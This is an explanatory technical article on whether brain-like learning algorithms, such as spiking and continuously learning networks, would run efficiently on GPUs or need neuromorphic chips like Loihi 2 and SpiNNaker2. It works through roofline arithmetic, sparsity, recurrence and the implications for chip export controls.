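# Would brain-like learning algorithms run well on GPUs or need neuromorphic hardware?

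## What makes a learning algorithm brain-like, and why does the choice of chip matter?

A brain-like learning algorithm is a machine learning method modelled on how the brain computes and learns, whether or not it copies individual neurons. Researchers have built many small ones, but none that works at a human level. Chip designers have built neuromorphic chips to suit these algorithms. These chips keep memory beside many small processing cores, which exchange brief signals modelled on those between neurons. Intel's Loihi and the University of Manchester's SpiNNaker are two of the best known. Most of today's AI runs instead on graphics processing units (GPUs), which are fastest at multiplying large tables of numbers.

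Engineers therefore disagree about whether brain-like algorithms would run well on GPUs or need neuromorphic chips. The answer also matters to governments, because the United States restricts exports of AI chips using measures that fit GPUs closely but may fit neuromorphic chips poorly.

### How a GPU runs an ordinary neural network

An ordinary artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. Learning means adjusting the weights. The weights of a layer form a matrix, so computing the layer's output is mainly matrix multiplication, which consists of a vast number of multiply-accumulate (MAC) operations. Each MAC multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running sum. The matrices are usually dense, meaning that every unit connects to every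 unit in the next layer, and the chip does all the multiplications even where one of the numbers is zero.

Google's *How to Think About GPUs* describes a modern AI GPU as little more than a set of cores specialised for matrix multiplication, connected to fast memory. Nvidia's H100 has 132 of these cores. The fast memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor. HBM holds the model's weights because the processor's on-chip memory, SRAM, is too small for them. SRAM is faster than HBM but takes up far more area per bit.

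GPUs are heavily specialised for matrix multiplication. Horace He's *Making Deep Learning Go Brrrr From First Principles* lists an older Nvidia chip at 312 teraflops (trillions of operations per second) for matrix multiplication and 19.5 for everything else, one sixteenth as much.

How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* lists three limits on a chip: how fast it does arithmetic, how fast it moves data in and out of memory, and how much memory it has. Whether arithmetic or data movement limits a program depends on its arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it does for each byte it moves from memory. According to *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, multiplying an N by P matrix of weights by a single input takes 2NP operations and moves NP + P numbers, or about two operations per number. Handling M inputs together, which is called batching, takes 2NPM operations but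 moves only NP + PM numbers, because the chip fetches each weight once and uses it for every input in the batch. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, going from one input to 256 raises the operations per number moved from about two to about 480.

According to the same chapter, it is extremely unusual for arithmetic to grow faster than data movement in this way, and this is a large part of why engineers favour designs built on matrix multiplication. So GPUs fit today's networks well partly because people kept the networks that suited the chips they had.

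GPUs are less well suited to work that isn't batched. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token all the weights must move from HBM to the processor, as *A3C3* (2026) explains. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports timings for this single-user case on four Nvidia GPUs, with models of 7 to 8 billion weights. The H100 has about eleven times the peak memory bandwidth of the smaller L4, but it reached only 27% of its peak while the L4 reached roughly 81%, so the H100's actual bandwidth was less than four times the L4's. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that fetching data from memory off the chip also takes roughly a hundred times as much energy as fetching it on the chip.

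### How a neuron in the cortex differs

Neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, signal to each other with spikes, which are brief all-or-nothing pulses. A neuron builds up charge as signals reach it and fires when the charge crosses a threshold. Common estimates of the average firing rate range from one spike every ten seconds to one per second, so nearly all neurons are silent at any moment, a property called activity sparsity. The cortex also has connection sparsity. Each neuron has thousands of connections, called synapses, but the cortex has billions of neurons, so each one reaches only a tiny share of the others.

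The brain's wiring is full of loops, and what a region does next depends on the state it was just in. Computer scientists call this recurrence. Because each time step needs the result of the one before, a machine normally has to compute the steps in order rather than in parallel.

Brains and artificial networks also differ in when they learn. Engineers usually train a network in one long phase with backpropagation, which carries error signals back through all the layers, and then freeze the weights. A brain keeps changing its synapses while it uses them. Many neuroscientists think that a synapse changes mainly in response to signals present at that synapse, sometimes together with a reward signal broadcast across a wide area. Software rules that work this way are called local learning rules. It is not yet established that they can replace backpropagation. The technology journalist Abhishek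 Jadhav notes in TechTarget's *Is neuromorphic computing the future of AI hardware?* that the best-known family of these rules has not produced leading results on large problems when used alone.

Continuous learning also interferes with batching. A thousand copies of a frozen network can share one set of weights, so a GPU can run them all as a batch. Once each copy learns from its own experience, their weights diverge, and the GPU has to fetch a separate set from memory for each copy. A designer could avoid this by sharing most weights across copies and letting only a small part vary, but that would differ from how brains learn.

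Designers of neuromorphic chips try to exploit the periods when neurons are silent. In *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing* (Scallan, 2026), Oliver Rhodes, who works on these systems at Manchester, explains that a neuron acts only when a spike triggers it, so his group's machines put processors to sleep until spikes arrive. This is called event-driven computation. Rhodes adds that the brain holds memories in its connections, with no separate store for loading data and returning results. Neuromorphic designers likewise keep data close to where the chip uses it, which saves the energy of moving it. The drawback, he says, is that this limits which algorithms the hardware can run.

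Suppose 1,000 units feed 1,000 others. A dense layer does a million MACs at every step. If only 20 of the units fire, and each connects to 100 targets, an event-driven machine does 2,000 synaptic operations, which is 500 times fewer. A synaptic operation is the work done when one spike passes through one connection. It is also simpler than a MAC because a spike is either present or absent, so the machine adds the connection's weight to the target's running total without multiplying. A GPU that treats the same network as a dense matrix still does the full million MACs.

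### Three meanings of "brain-like"

People use the word for quite different things, and the case for special hardware changes with the meaning.

Some people use "brain-like" to mean a simulation of neurons in biological detail, including their voltages, their branching input fibres (dendrites) and the chemistry of their synapses. The extreme case is whole brain emulation, a working copy of one particular brain. Neuroscientists build smaller simulations to learn how brain tissue works, and Rhodes lists this as one of the two main uses of neuromorphic machines.

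His other use is AI, where the usual model is a spiking neural network. Its units keep an internal state over time and send spikes, but the designer leaves out most of the biology and keeps only a threshold, a rule for how the internal state fades, and the weights.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, uses a looser definition still. He writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can figure things out and get things done as adults and groups of adults do. In *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, revised in July 2024, he calls an AGI brain-like if its code uses "similar algorithmic ingredients" to those behind human intelligence, whether its makers took them from neuroscience or reinvented them. Some of these ingredients, such as learning by prediction and learning from reward, are already common in machine learning. He also assumes online learning, where the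 system keeps learning as it runs, and a certain kind of planning with a model of the world. He treats spikes and dendrites as optional and expects developers to leave out whatever they can, much as the Wright brothers studied soaring birds closely but left out the flapping. He also points out that people born without a cerebellum, a large structure at the back of the brain, can still live independently and hold down a job.

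On this account, an algorithm can be brain-like without spikes, the pulses neurons use to send signals along their fibres. If the useful part is the learning rule, or the way the system combines prediction with reward, a program can represent the information that spikes carry as ordinary numbers in a matrix. Byrnes likens this to compiling the same C code for different processors. He writes that he doesn't really care whether algorithms with the features he assumes could run on a GPU in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library.

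The comparison with compiling shows that a translation should exist, but not that it would run fast, since code that suits one processor can run slowly on another. Rhodes observes that the brain's algorithm and hardware evolved together over millions of years, each fitted to the other. The learning principles might therefore depend on sparse events that the brain handles efficiently but a chip made for dense matrices would not. Nobody can check whether they do, because nobody has the algorithm. In a later essay, *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes himself says that there are dozens of mutually contradictory theories of what the layers of the cortex do, and that the simulations behind them are toy models.

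The choice of hardware still matters for an algorithm without spikes. A brain-like algorithm in Byrnes's sense might use plain numbers and still be sparse and recurrent, with weights that change continually. These properties are hard to fit into dense matrices and large batches, so how well the algorithm ran on a GPU would depend on how many of them it kept. Evidence about spiking networks is therefore only partly relevant to his kind of algorithm, and results for ordinary networks that are sparse or recurrent may be more relevant.

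### What it would mean to run well

Asking whether a brain-like algorithm would run well on a GPU combines three questions: whether a GPU can run it at all, how much time and energy it would use, and whether a chip that used less of either would change which hardware people buy.

GPUs could almost certainly at least run brain-like learning algorithms. They are programmable, and Byrnes notes that neuroscientists simulate biological neurons on conventional chips all the time. The main obstacle would be a network that needed more memory than the available machines have.

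The real disagreement is over how much time and energy the algorithms need, and the two limits can matter separately. A robot has to react in time however much power it can draw, while a battery-powered sensor may have all day but almost no power. Recurrence mostly adds time, because extra chips do not speed up a step that is waiting for the previous one. Moving weights in and out of memory takes both time and energy.

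Lower running costs may not decide which chips people buy. Byrnes argues that nobody would much mind if a silicon AGI took up 10,000 times the volume of a brain and drew 1,000 times the power. Taking the usual figure of 20 watts for a brain, that is 20 kilowatts, or about $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is cheap for skilled work. This excludes the price of the chips, which is likely the larger expense. Software also favors GPUs. Jadhav reports that each neuromorphic platform has its own programming tools, with no shared framework as mature as PyTorch, and that neuromorphic hardware has not yet been shown to beat the alternatives in any high-volume use. He expects it to remain a niche complement to GPUs.

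All of that assumes the buyer can choose any chip. A buyer cut off from the best GPUs by export controls would instead compare a neuromorphic chip with an older or weaker GPU. The neuromorphic chip could be worth having for that buyer even if it would lose to the best GPUs.

### The policy stake

Current efforts to govern advanced AI rely on the fact that training a leading model takes an enormous number of chips, which few companies can afford and which governments can find. Byrnes thinks this would not hold for a brain-like AGI. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that about one consumer gaming GPU would be enough to train it as well as run it. He bases this on his own views of what the brain computes, and no experiment backs it. If he is roughly right, tens of thousands of actors could train such a system, and knowing where the large data centres are would help governments only a little.

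In that world a government could hardly stop the training. It might still limit how many copies anyone could run, since a million copies need far more hardware than one, and that hardware would be the main thing left to control. Byrnes is pessimistic even about this, because he expects that by the time AGI arrives, the world will already have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies at human speed.

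The US controls describe that hardware in terms taken from the GPU. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, covers both advanced AI chips and HBM under ECCN 3A090. Its main measure of a chip is total processing performance (TPP), which is twice the peak number of MACs per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the inputs. The older Nvidia chip in He's example can do 156 trillion MACs per second on 16-bit inputs, so its TPP is 4,992. A second measure, performance density, divides TPP by the area of the chip's logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind found in advanced chips.

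High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a natural target for controls as long as AI runs on GPUs. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) explains that data-centre GPUs generally rely on it, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* adds that limited capacity for stacking it and joining it to processors has repeatedly held back production. But a chip that adds up weights as spikes arrive, and stores those weights in SRAM beside its cores, might do much brain-like computation with a low total processing performance (TPP) and no HBM.

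## Which parts of brain-like computation does a GPU do badly?

A GPU gets close to its advertised speed only on programs that do a lot of arithmetic on each byte they fetch from memory. Brain-like algorithms do very little arithmetic per byte, and they can also leave most of the chip idle between steps. How much speed the GPU loses depends on the size of the network, how often its neurons fire and whether it keeps learning.

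### The roofline model

Engineers estimate the top speed of a program with the roofline model, which sets two ceilings. One is the chip's peak rate of arithmetic. The other is the program's arithmetic intensity multiplied by the chip's memory bandwidth, because a program that does two operations per byte can do only two operations for each byte that arrives. The attainable speed is the lower of the two:

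attainable speed = min(peak arithmetic, arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

The ceilings meet at the ridge point, which is peak arithmetic divided by bandwidth. Memory limits any program whose intensity falls below that point.

NVIDIA lists its current Rubin GPU at 4,000 teraflops for dense 16-bit matrix multiplication and 19.2 terabytes per second of bandwidth, so its ridge point is about 208 operations per byte. For the older H100, NVIDIA lists 1,979 teraflops and 3.35 terabytes per second, but the teraflops figure assumes that the chip can skip half the multiplications. According to a footnote in NVIDIA's datasheet, the dense figure is half that, so the H100's ridge point is about 295. Smaller number formats raise the ridge point. NVIDIA rates Blackwell Ultra at 5,000 teraflops on 8-bit numbers and 15,000 on 4-bit numbers, with 8 terabytes per second of bandwidth, so its ridge points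 are 625 and 1,875.

Multiplying a dense matrix of 16-bit weights by a single input takes two operations for each two-byte weight, an intensity of one operation per byte. On Rubin that caps the speed at 19.2 teraflops, about 0.5% of the peak, and reaching the ridge would take a batch of about 208 inputs. A spiking network that fetches five bytes and does one addition for each connection has an intensity of 0.2, which caps it at almost four trillion additions per second, about 0.1% of the peak. A program can still run fast enough at such a small fraction of the GPU's peak speed.

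### A small spiking network in numbers

The usual unit in a spiking network is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Time advances in steps, often of a millisecond or less. The following equations are close to those in Scheffler (2026), in *Acceleration of Sparse and Irregular Workloads through Energy-Efficient Stream Extensions*, a doctoral thesis at ETH Zurich. For neuron *j* at step *t*:

I_j(t) = Σ_k w_jk × s_k(t−1)

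v_j(t) = α × v_j(t−1) + I_j(t) − θ × s_j(t−1)

s_j(t) = 1 if v_j(t) ≥ θ, otherwise 0

The first line adds up the weights *w* of the connections on which a spike has just arrived (*s* is 1 for a neuron that fired and 0 for one that didn't). The second updates the neuron's internal state *v*. It multiplies the old state by α so that it decays, adds the new input, and subtracts the firing threshold θ if the neuron has just fired. If the state decays with a time constant of 20 milliseconds, α is about 0.95 for a one-millisecond step. The third line decides whether the neuron fires.

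Only the first line involves connections, and a GPU can compute it in two ways. The dense method stores a full matrix of weights, with zeros where no connection exists, and multiplies it by the list of spikes. The event-driven method stores a list of each neuron's targets and their weights. When a neuron fires, the GPU adds each weight to its target's running total.

Suppose a network has 10,000 neurons with 1,000 connections each, and each neuron fires once per second on average. If the simulation runs in one-millisecond steps, the dense method needs 10,000 × 10,000, or 100 million, multiply-accumulate operations per step. In the event-driven method, about 10 neurons fire in each step and each reaches 1,000 targets, which makes 10,000 synaptic operations, or 10,000 times fewer. Skipping the silent neurons reduces the count by a factor of 1,000, and skipping the missing connections reduces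 it by another factor of 10.

The saving in memory traffic is smaller. A dense weight can take one byte, because its position in the matrix identifies the connection. An entry in a list needs about five bytes, one for the weight and four to identify the target neuron. So the dense method reads 100 megabytes per step and the event-driven method reads 50 kilobytes. At the H100's 3.35 terabytes per second, the dense read takes about 30 microseconds and the event-driven read takes about 15 nanoseconds.

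No GPU could finish the second read in 15 nanoseconds. HBM takes several hundred nanoseconds to answer even a small request, and a GPU hides this delay by having many requests under way at once. If each request takes half a microsecond, the H100 needs about 1.7 megabytes in transit to use its full bandwidth, which is 34 times what the event-driven version reads in a step. Starting each step also takes time. If all the fixed delays in a step add up to roughly 5 microseconds, the dense version takes about 35 microseconds and the event-driven version about 5, so reading 2,000 times fewer bytes makes the network only seven times faster. The roofline model leaves out these delays, so it greatly overestimates the speed of small, sparse networks.

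Both versions still run much faster than real time, since each step simulates one millisecond. Either would be fast enough for a robot that only has to operate in real time.

### Irregular sparsity

Most of a GPU's arithmetic capacity is in its matrix units, which NVIDIA calls Tensor Cores and which work on solid rectangular blocks of numbers called tiles. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes small language models trained with most of their weights at zero. It explains that when the remaining weights are scattered, the chip can no longer copy solid tiles out of HBM, reuses less of the data it fetches, and usually can't use the Tensor Cores at all. That leaves the general-purpose cores, which on an H100 reach about 60 teraflops, compared with 989 for the Tensor Cores. On that ratio alone, skipping the zeros should be faster once fewer than about 6% of the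 weights are nonzero, but in the paper's tests it was faster only below 1%.

The general-purpose cores run threads in groups of 32 that carry out the same instruction together, so a group saves time only if all 32 threads have nothing to do. Qin (2026), in *Collapse or Preserve*, tried five ways of speeding up one layer of a spiking network on the GPU of an Apple M3 Max, with 10% of the units firing at each step. None saved time by skipping the zeros from inactive units. Two ran up to 1.4 times faster than ordinary dense code, but for unrelated reasons such as better compilation. Another two were slower, because they read memory irregularly or found few whole rows of zeros to drop. The last, which Qin wrote by hand, ran at a hundredth of the speed of the manufacturer's dense routine.

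Qin calls this failure fundamental, but the argument depends heavily on the firing rate. If each unit fires independently with a 10% chance, all 32 units in a group are silent only 3.4% of the time, so skipping silent groups could speed things up by at most 4%. At one spike per second and one-millisecond steps, each unit has a 0.1% chance of firing per step, and about 97% of groups are silent. Skipping them could make the computation about 32 times faster. This is still far from a thousandfold speed-up, because each remaining group does 32 threads' worth of work, usually for a single spike.

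GPUs also handle scattered memory access badly. GPU memory delivers data in blocks of at least 32 bytes, so fetching one isolated weight wastes most of the block. The event-driven method mostly avoids this when it reads, because each neuron's list of targets is stored in one continuous stretch. But its additions are scattered, because the targets can be anywhere in memory, and when two spikes reach the same target at once, one addition has to wait. A network that filled the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory would have about 64 megabytes of running totals. The chip's 50-megabyte cache can hold most of them, so most of these additions don't need to go out to HBM.

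*Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025), a survey, names uneven load and irregular memory access as main problems. If one neuron has 10,000 connections and its neighbours have 100, the cores processing the neighbours finish early and wait.

Papers on spiking simulators usually report speed rather than the share of a GPU's arithmetic capacity that the network uses, so the closest measurements come from sparse matrix multiplication. *Libra* (2025) gives figures for two programs that do this on an H100. They reached 4 to 8.5 teraflops, around 1% of the dense 16-bit peak or less, and used 367 to 445 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, while every H100 on NVIDIA's datasheet has at least 2,000 gigabytes per second. Neither peak arithmetic speed nor memory bandwidth was therefore the limit, which suggests that irregular memory access and uneven load slowed the programs down.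 *Libra* also reports that in very sparse matrices the useful share of the Tensor Cores' work can fall to 12.5%.

Scheffler collected the best published results for multiplying a sparse matrix by a dense vector, the operation closest to the first line of the neuron equations. The best results used 1.6% of peak 64-bit arithmetic capacity on Nvidia's V100 and 2.9% on its A100. Two consumer cards reached 17% and 27%, but only because they have so few 64-bit units. In his own tests with 32-bit numbers, two GPUs appeared to be 96% and 87% occupied, while their active cores used only 2.1% and 0.75% of their arithmetic capacity. A monitoring tool that shows a GPU as busy may be counting threads that are waiting for memory.

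Better software would not raise the A100 figure much. Each nonzero number in a sparse matrix takes about 12 bytes, eight for the value and four for its position, and needs two operations. With the A100's bandwidth of about 1.6 terabytes per second and its 64-bit peak of 9.7 teraflops, the roofline model puts the limit at roughly 2.7% of that peak, about what the best program reached. Ordinary processors have the same problem, and those in Scheffler's comparison reached between 0.7% and 4.7%. A spiking network he ran on a simulated cluster of small general-purpose cores used 9.3% of their arithmetic units before he added hardware for irregular reads.

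### Recurrence

During training, a transformer (the usual design for language models) can process every word of a text at once because the whole text is already available, while a recurrent network has to take its steps in order.

Each step of the simulation adds fixed delays. In the simplest arrangement, the CPU launches a small program on the GPU for each step, and all the GPU's cores wait for the slowest to finish, since any neuron may need a spike from any other. A launch typically takes a few microseconds. Programmers can reduce this delay by submitting a long chain of launches at once, which is the purpose of NVIDIA's CUDA Graphs, or by keeping one program running on the GPU for the whole simulation, but the cores must still wait for each other at every step.

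At 5 microseconds per step, simulating one second of network activity in one-millisecond steps takes at least 5 milliseconds, so the network can run at most 200 times faster than real time. Adding more GPUs doesn't raise that limit and may lower it, because the GPUs have to exchange spikes before any of them can continue.

Such delays seem to matter more than bandwidth for networks the size of a standard benchmark, which models a small patch of cortex with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million connections. *Constructive community race* (2025), a review of work on the benchmark, describes a comparison of four GPUs running the same simulator. The RTX 4090, a gaming card, was the fastest, ahead of the V100 and A100, which are made for data centres. The A100 has about one and a half times the 4090's memory bandwidth, so bandwidth can't have decided the result. The 4090's higher clock speed and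 larger cache are likelier reasons.

Recurrence also takes a lot of time on other kinds of chip. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) breaks down the time spent simulating the same cortex model on four processors that hold everything in on-chip memory. Updating the neurons took less time than any other phase, and the remaining time was spent sorting, exchanging and delivering spikes.

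### Event-driven timing

A neuromorphic core can sit idle between spikes, but a GPU program normally updates every neuron at every step, because each neuron's state leaks a little and might have crossed the threshold. In the example network, reading and writing a four-byte state for each of the 10,000 neurons, nearly all of them silent, moves 80 kilobytes per step, compared with 50 kilobytes for the connections of the 10 neurons that fired.

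The spikes also create very little work for the chip. Blackwell Ultra has 160 cores with 128 general-purpose arithmetic units each, or 20,480 units. If the example's 10,000 synaptic operations were spread evenly over them, fewer than half of the units would have even one addition to do in each step. Shorter steps make this worse. Recording spike times to a tenth of a millisecond takes ten times as many steps, with an average of one spike in each. The number of synaptic operations per second stays the same, but the total time lost to fixed delays grows tenfold.

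A network with more spikes or more neurons uses more of the chip's capacity. The table below uses the same 1,000 connections per neuron, one-millisecond steps and H100 bandwidth, and includes only the time to read weights.

| Neurons | Spikes per neuron per second | Synaptic operations per step | Dense read | Event-driven read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 30 microseconds | 15 nanoseconds |
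| 10,000 | 10 | 100,000 | 30 microseconds | 150 nanoseconds |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 million | 30 microseconds | 1.5 microseconds |
| 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 | 3 milliseconds | 150 nanoseconds |
| 1 million | 1 | 1 million | 0.3 seconds | 1.5 microseconds |
| 10 million | 1 | 10 million | 30 seconds | 15 microseconds |

The dense method falls behind real time somewhere between 10,000 and 100,000 neurons. At a million neurons, its matrix takes up a terabyte, which no single GPU can hold, so the last two dense figures are hypothetical. The event-driven read grows only in proportion to the number of spikes. It takes longer than the 5 microseconds of fixed delay at a little over 3 million neurons firing once per second, or about 300,000 firing ten times per second.

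Memory capacity is the next obstacle. At five bytes per connection, an 80-gigabyte H100 can hold about 16 million of these neurons. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) also identifies GPU memory as the limiting factor for large simulations.

A small-scale test in *Spark* (2026), which presents a new framework for spiking networks, is close to the worked example. It used pools of about 10,000 units and compared the framework with Brian2, an established simulator. Brian2's GPU version was slower than all of its CPU versions. *Spark* suggests that the network may have been too small to benefit from the GPU version, and adds that delivering spikes, which the simulations did a great deal, slows that version badly. The new framework ran between 5 and 350 times faster than Brian2's C++ version, depending on how often the simulation was paused for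 interaction. Developers testing their own product tend to choose conditions that suit it, but a range that wide suggests the software can matter as much as the chip.

### Continuous learning

If a GPU runs 256 copies of the 10,000-neuron network in its dense form, each with its own inputs but all with the same frozen weights, it reads the shared 100 megabytes of weights once per step and does 512 operations per byte. That is just under the H100's ridge point of about 590 for 8-bit numbers, so a step takes about as long for 256 copies as for one, roughly 30 microseconds.

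If each copy learns, the GPU must read 256 separate matrices, or 25.6 gigabytes, at each step. This takes 7.6 milliseconds, more than seven times as long as the millisecond that the step simulates. If the learning rule changes every weight at every step, the GPU must also write them back, which doubles the time to about 15 milliseconds. With separate weights, the intensity stays at about two operations per byte however many copies there are.

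The event-driven version loses much less without shared weights, because different copies mostly need different parts of the weight data. With 10 of 10,000 neurons firing in each copy, the 256 copies produce 2,560 spikes per step. If the copies fire independently, these spikes come from about 2,260 different neurons, so sharing the weights would reduce reading by only about 12%. It would reduce storage much more, from 12.8 gigabytes for 256 sets of connections to 50 megabytes for one.

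Running copies side by side also spreads the fixed delays across them, whether or not they share weights. All 256 event-driven copies read 12.8 megabytes per step, which takes about 4 microseconds. One launch can cover them all, so the GPU does 256 times the work in less than twice the time. Continuous learning therefore carries a heavy penalty for dense networks run in many copies, but a mild one for networks that are already very sparse.

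Changing the weights can also waste memory bandwidth. Many local learning rules adjust a neuron's incoming connections when it fires, but the event-driven method sorts connections by the neuron they come from, so a neuron's thousand incoming connections are scattered across memory. Fetching them in 32-byte blocks moves about 32 kilobytes to reach 5 kilobytes of useful data. A program can keep a second index sorted by receiving neuron, but this uses more memory.

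Sparse weights cause a different problem for backpropagation. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* explains that although most weights are zero, computing the weight updates still requires multiplying two dense matrices, because the choice of which weights to keep is revised throughout training. As the network gets sparser, this dense step comes to account for most of the computation. A local rule that updates only existing connections avoids this step, though a brain-like learner that grows new connections would need a way to choose them.

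### Which penalties would remain

The launch delays mostly affect small networks. They matter much less once a network has several million neurons, or when enough smaller networks run together. Poor software also explains some of the slowdown. Brian2's result reflects how that one simulator delivers spikes, and Qin's hundredfold slowdown came from comparing a new routine with one that Apple's engineers had spent years refining.

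Recurrence is inherent to brain-like computation, so a chip can only make each step faster, by reducing the distance a spike travels and the time the cores wait for each other.

Scattered connections are a more debatable case. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* argues that sparse models can never match the efficiency of dense ones on any hardware, because a chip that can send any weight to any arithmetic circuit needs space for wiring and so fits less arithmetic than a chip built for dense tiles. This seems right if efficiency means operations per second from a given area of silicon. But a sparse network can still take less time or energy overall if it needs far fewer operations. The example network needs 10,000 times fewer than its dense version, so it would be more efficient overall even on hardware a hundred times less efficient per operation. A language model that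 kept one weight in twenty would need only about 20 times fewer operations, which would not make up for the same hardware's inefficiency.

The GPU's design, rather than the algorithm, makes the memory traffic unavoidable. Learners with different weights need separate storage on any machine, but a GPU keeps most of that storage in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), away from its arithmetic units. A large event-driven network does one addition for every five bytes it fetches from HBM, so even with perfect software, an H100 could do only about 670 billion synaptic operations per second, less than 0.1% of its dense 16-bit peak.

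## How do neuromorphic chips do the same work?

A neuromorphic chip keeps its weights in the memory beside each core, so it avoids a GPU's traffic to and from HBM. When a neuron fires, its core sends a short message to the cores that hold the neuron's targets, and those cores read the weights from their own memory. Many designs also let a core adjust its own weights.

### One spike through a Loihi 2 chip

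Loihi 2 is a research chip that Intel introduced in 2021. According to Intel's *Taking Neuromorphic Computing to the Next Level with Loihi 2*, the chip has up to 128 neuron cores in an 8-by-16 grid, each with 192 KB of SRAM. Each core's memory holds the internal states of up to 8,192 neurons and the weights of their incoming connections.

Suppose neuron A has a firing threshold of 100 and an internal state of 96. Its core runs a short program that describes how the neuron behaves. The program multiplies the state by 0.95, so that it decays to about 91, then adds 12 from newly arrived spikes. The result, 103, is over the threshold, so the program resets the state and issues a spike.

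The core then looks up which cores hold A's targets and sends each one a message. The message passes from router to router, along one axis of the grid and then the other. It specifies only which list of connections the receiving core should read, and carries no weights.

The receiving core finds that list in its own SRAM and adds each weight to its target's input. If neuron B has a state of 60 and the connection from A has a weight of 20, B's state decays to 57 and then rises to 77. That is below the threshold, so B does not fire and sends no messages.

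Loihi 2 can also change the weight. It keeps a trace of each neuron's recent activity, which is a number that jumps when the neuron fires and then fades. Ma, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Darwin3*, present a Chinese chip of the same general kind and give the equations for a common family of learning rules, spike-timing-dependent plasticity. In simplified form, the rule for the connection from A to B is:

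when B fires, *w* increases by η × r × (trace of A)

when A fires, *w* decreases by η × r × (trace of B)

Here η sets the speed of learning and r is a third factor, such as a reward. The rule strengthens the connection if A fired shortly before B, because A may then have helped cause B's spike. It weakens the connection if A fired shortly after B. If B fires five steps after A, A's trace has faded from 1 to about 0.77. With η at 4 and r at 1, the weight rises by about 3.1, and a chip that stores whole numbers would record the new weight as 23.

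Programmers can write their own learning rules using these traces. On the first Loihi, the third factor was a reward signal that the chip broadcast to many connections at once. Loihi 2 can give each receiving neuron its own value for the third factor. Intel added this partly to support several local approximations of backpropagation that need a separate error signal for each neuron.

Everything except the message happens inside individual cores, which gives the chip a great deal of memory bandwidth. Intel lists a total of 16 petabytes per second for Hala Point, a machine with 1,152 Loihi 2 chips. That is about 14 terabytes per second for each chip, which has a die of 31 square millimetres, and roughly four times the bandwidth of an H100.

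Loihi 2 still works in time steps, and its cores wait for each other before starting the next one. The wait is much shorter than on a GPU. Intel gives a minimum of under 200 nanoseconds for a step across the whole chip, compared with the roughly 5 microseconds of fixed delay assumed earlier for a GPU. Steps with many spikes take longer.

Loihi 2 can also run networks that don't spike in the biological sense. Each message can carry a whole number of up to 32 bits, and the receiving core multiplies the weight by that number. Intel uses this for a type of network whose units compute graded values but send a message only when their value has changed significantly. A brain-like algorithm without spikes could therefore benefit from Loihi 2, as long as most of its values changed slowly or rarely.

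### SpiNNaker2's programmable cores

Engineers at TU Dresden and the University of Manchester designed SpiNNaker2 to simulate neurons in software rather than with neuron circuits. The chip has 152 small ARM processors of the kind found in microcontrollers, each with 128 KB of SRAM. Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues explain in *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (2026) that it can therefore run any neuron model or learning rule that fits in a core's memory.

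A spike leaves its core as a 40-bit packet that identifies the neuron that fired. A router in the middle of the chip looks up this identity in a table of up to 16,000 entries to find where to send copies. If the targets are on several chips, one packet travels along the shared part of the route and the routers copy it only where the paths divide. The packet can also carry up to 128 bits of extra data, such as an error signal.

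The receiving core's hardware queues incoming spikes while the processor works or sleeps, so the processor doesn't have to stop for each packet. A timer wakes all the cores at each step, typically every millisecond. Each core processes the spikes from the previous step, adds the weights to the inputs of its neurons, updates the neurons and goes back to sleep. A core with many spikes to process can raise its voltage and double its clock speed for that step alone.

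Doing this in software takes time. Scholze and colleagues measured up to 12 million synaptic events per second on a core running at 300 MHz, or about 25 clock cycles per event, though each event amounts to one addition. They also warn that an overloaded core can lose synchronization with the others, so two runs of the same network may not match exactly.

Each core also has a block of 64 multiply-accumulate units for ordinary neural networks. These units share some limits with a GPU's matrix units. In tests, they reached 78% of their peak speed on transformer layers that multiply one matrix by another, but only 16 to 19% on layers that process a single input, because such a layer fills just one of the block's four rows.

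Unlike Loihi 2, SpiNNaker2 can use external memory. It has two connections to LPDDR4, a type of memory common in phones, with up to 4 GB on each. Together they transfer about 6.4 gigabytes per second, roughly 1/500 the rate of the H100's HBM. When a matrix layer is too large for the chip's SRAM, most of the running time goes to moving data to and from this memory. The standard software for spiking networks can't yet store weights in external memory.

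### Three other designs

Darwin3, from Zhejiang University and Zhejiang Lab, is closer to Loihi 2, and it supports programmable learning on the chip. It has 575 neuron cores, each of which can update up to 4,096 neurons one after another. Its instructions combine several steps that neuron models often need, so a simple leaky neuron takes two instructions besides loading and storing, and a basic spike-timing rule takes four. Ma and colleagues also designed a compact way to store connections. For example, if a neuron connects to a run of consecutive neurons, the core stores the first target and the number of targets instead of a list of every target.

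BrainScaleS-2, from Heidelberg University, computes partly with analogue circuits. A digital chip stores a neuron's state as a number and calculates each new value. In BrainScaleS-2, the state is a voltage in a circuit whose behaviour follows the neuron's equations, so the voltage decays and the inputs add up continuously without the chip having to calculate each new value. The circuits run roughly a thousand times faster than biological neurons.

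The main drawback of analogue chips is size, because each neuron needs its own circuit, while a digital core can use the same arithmetic unit for thousands of neurons. Ma and colleagues list BrainScaleS-2 as a 65-nanometre chip with four groups of 128 neurons and 6-bit weights. Its 512 neurons have 256 inputs each, which makes about 131,000 synapses. Analogue circuits also differ slightly because of manufacturing imperfections, so users have to calibrate them. Researchers can program the chip with their own learning rules, using small embedded processors beside the synapses, so Ma and colleagues seem to overstate the limits when they write that it supports only fixed rules.

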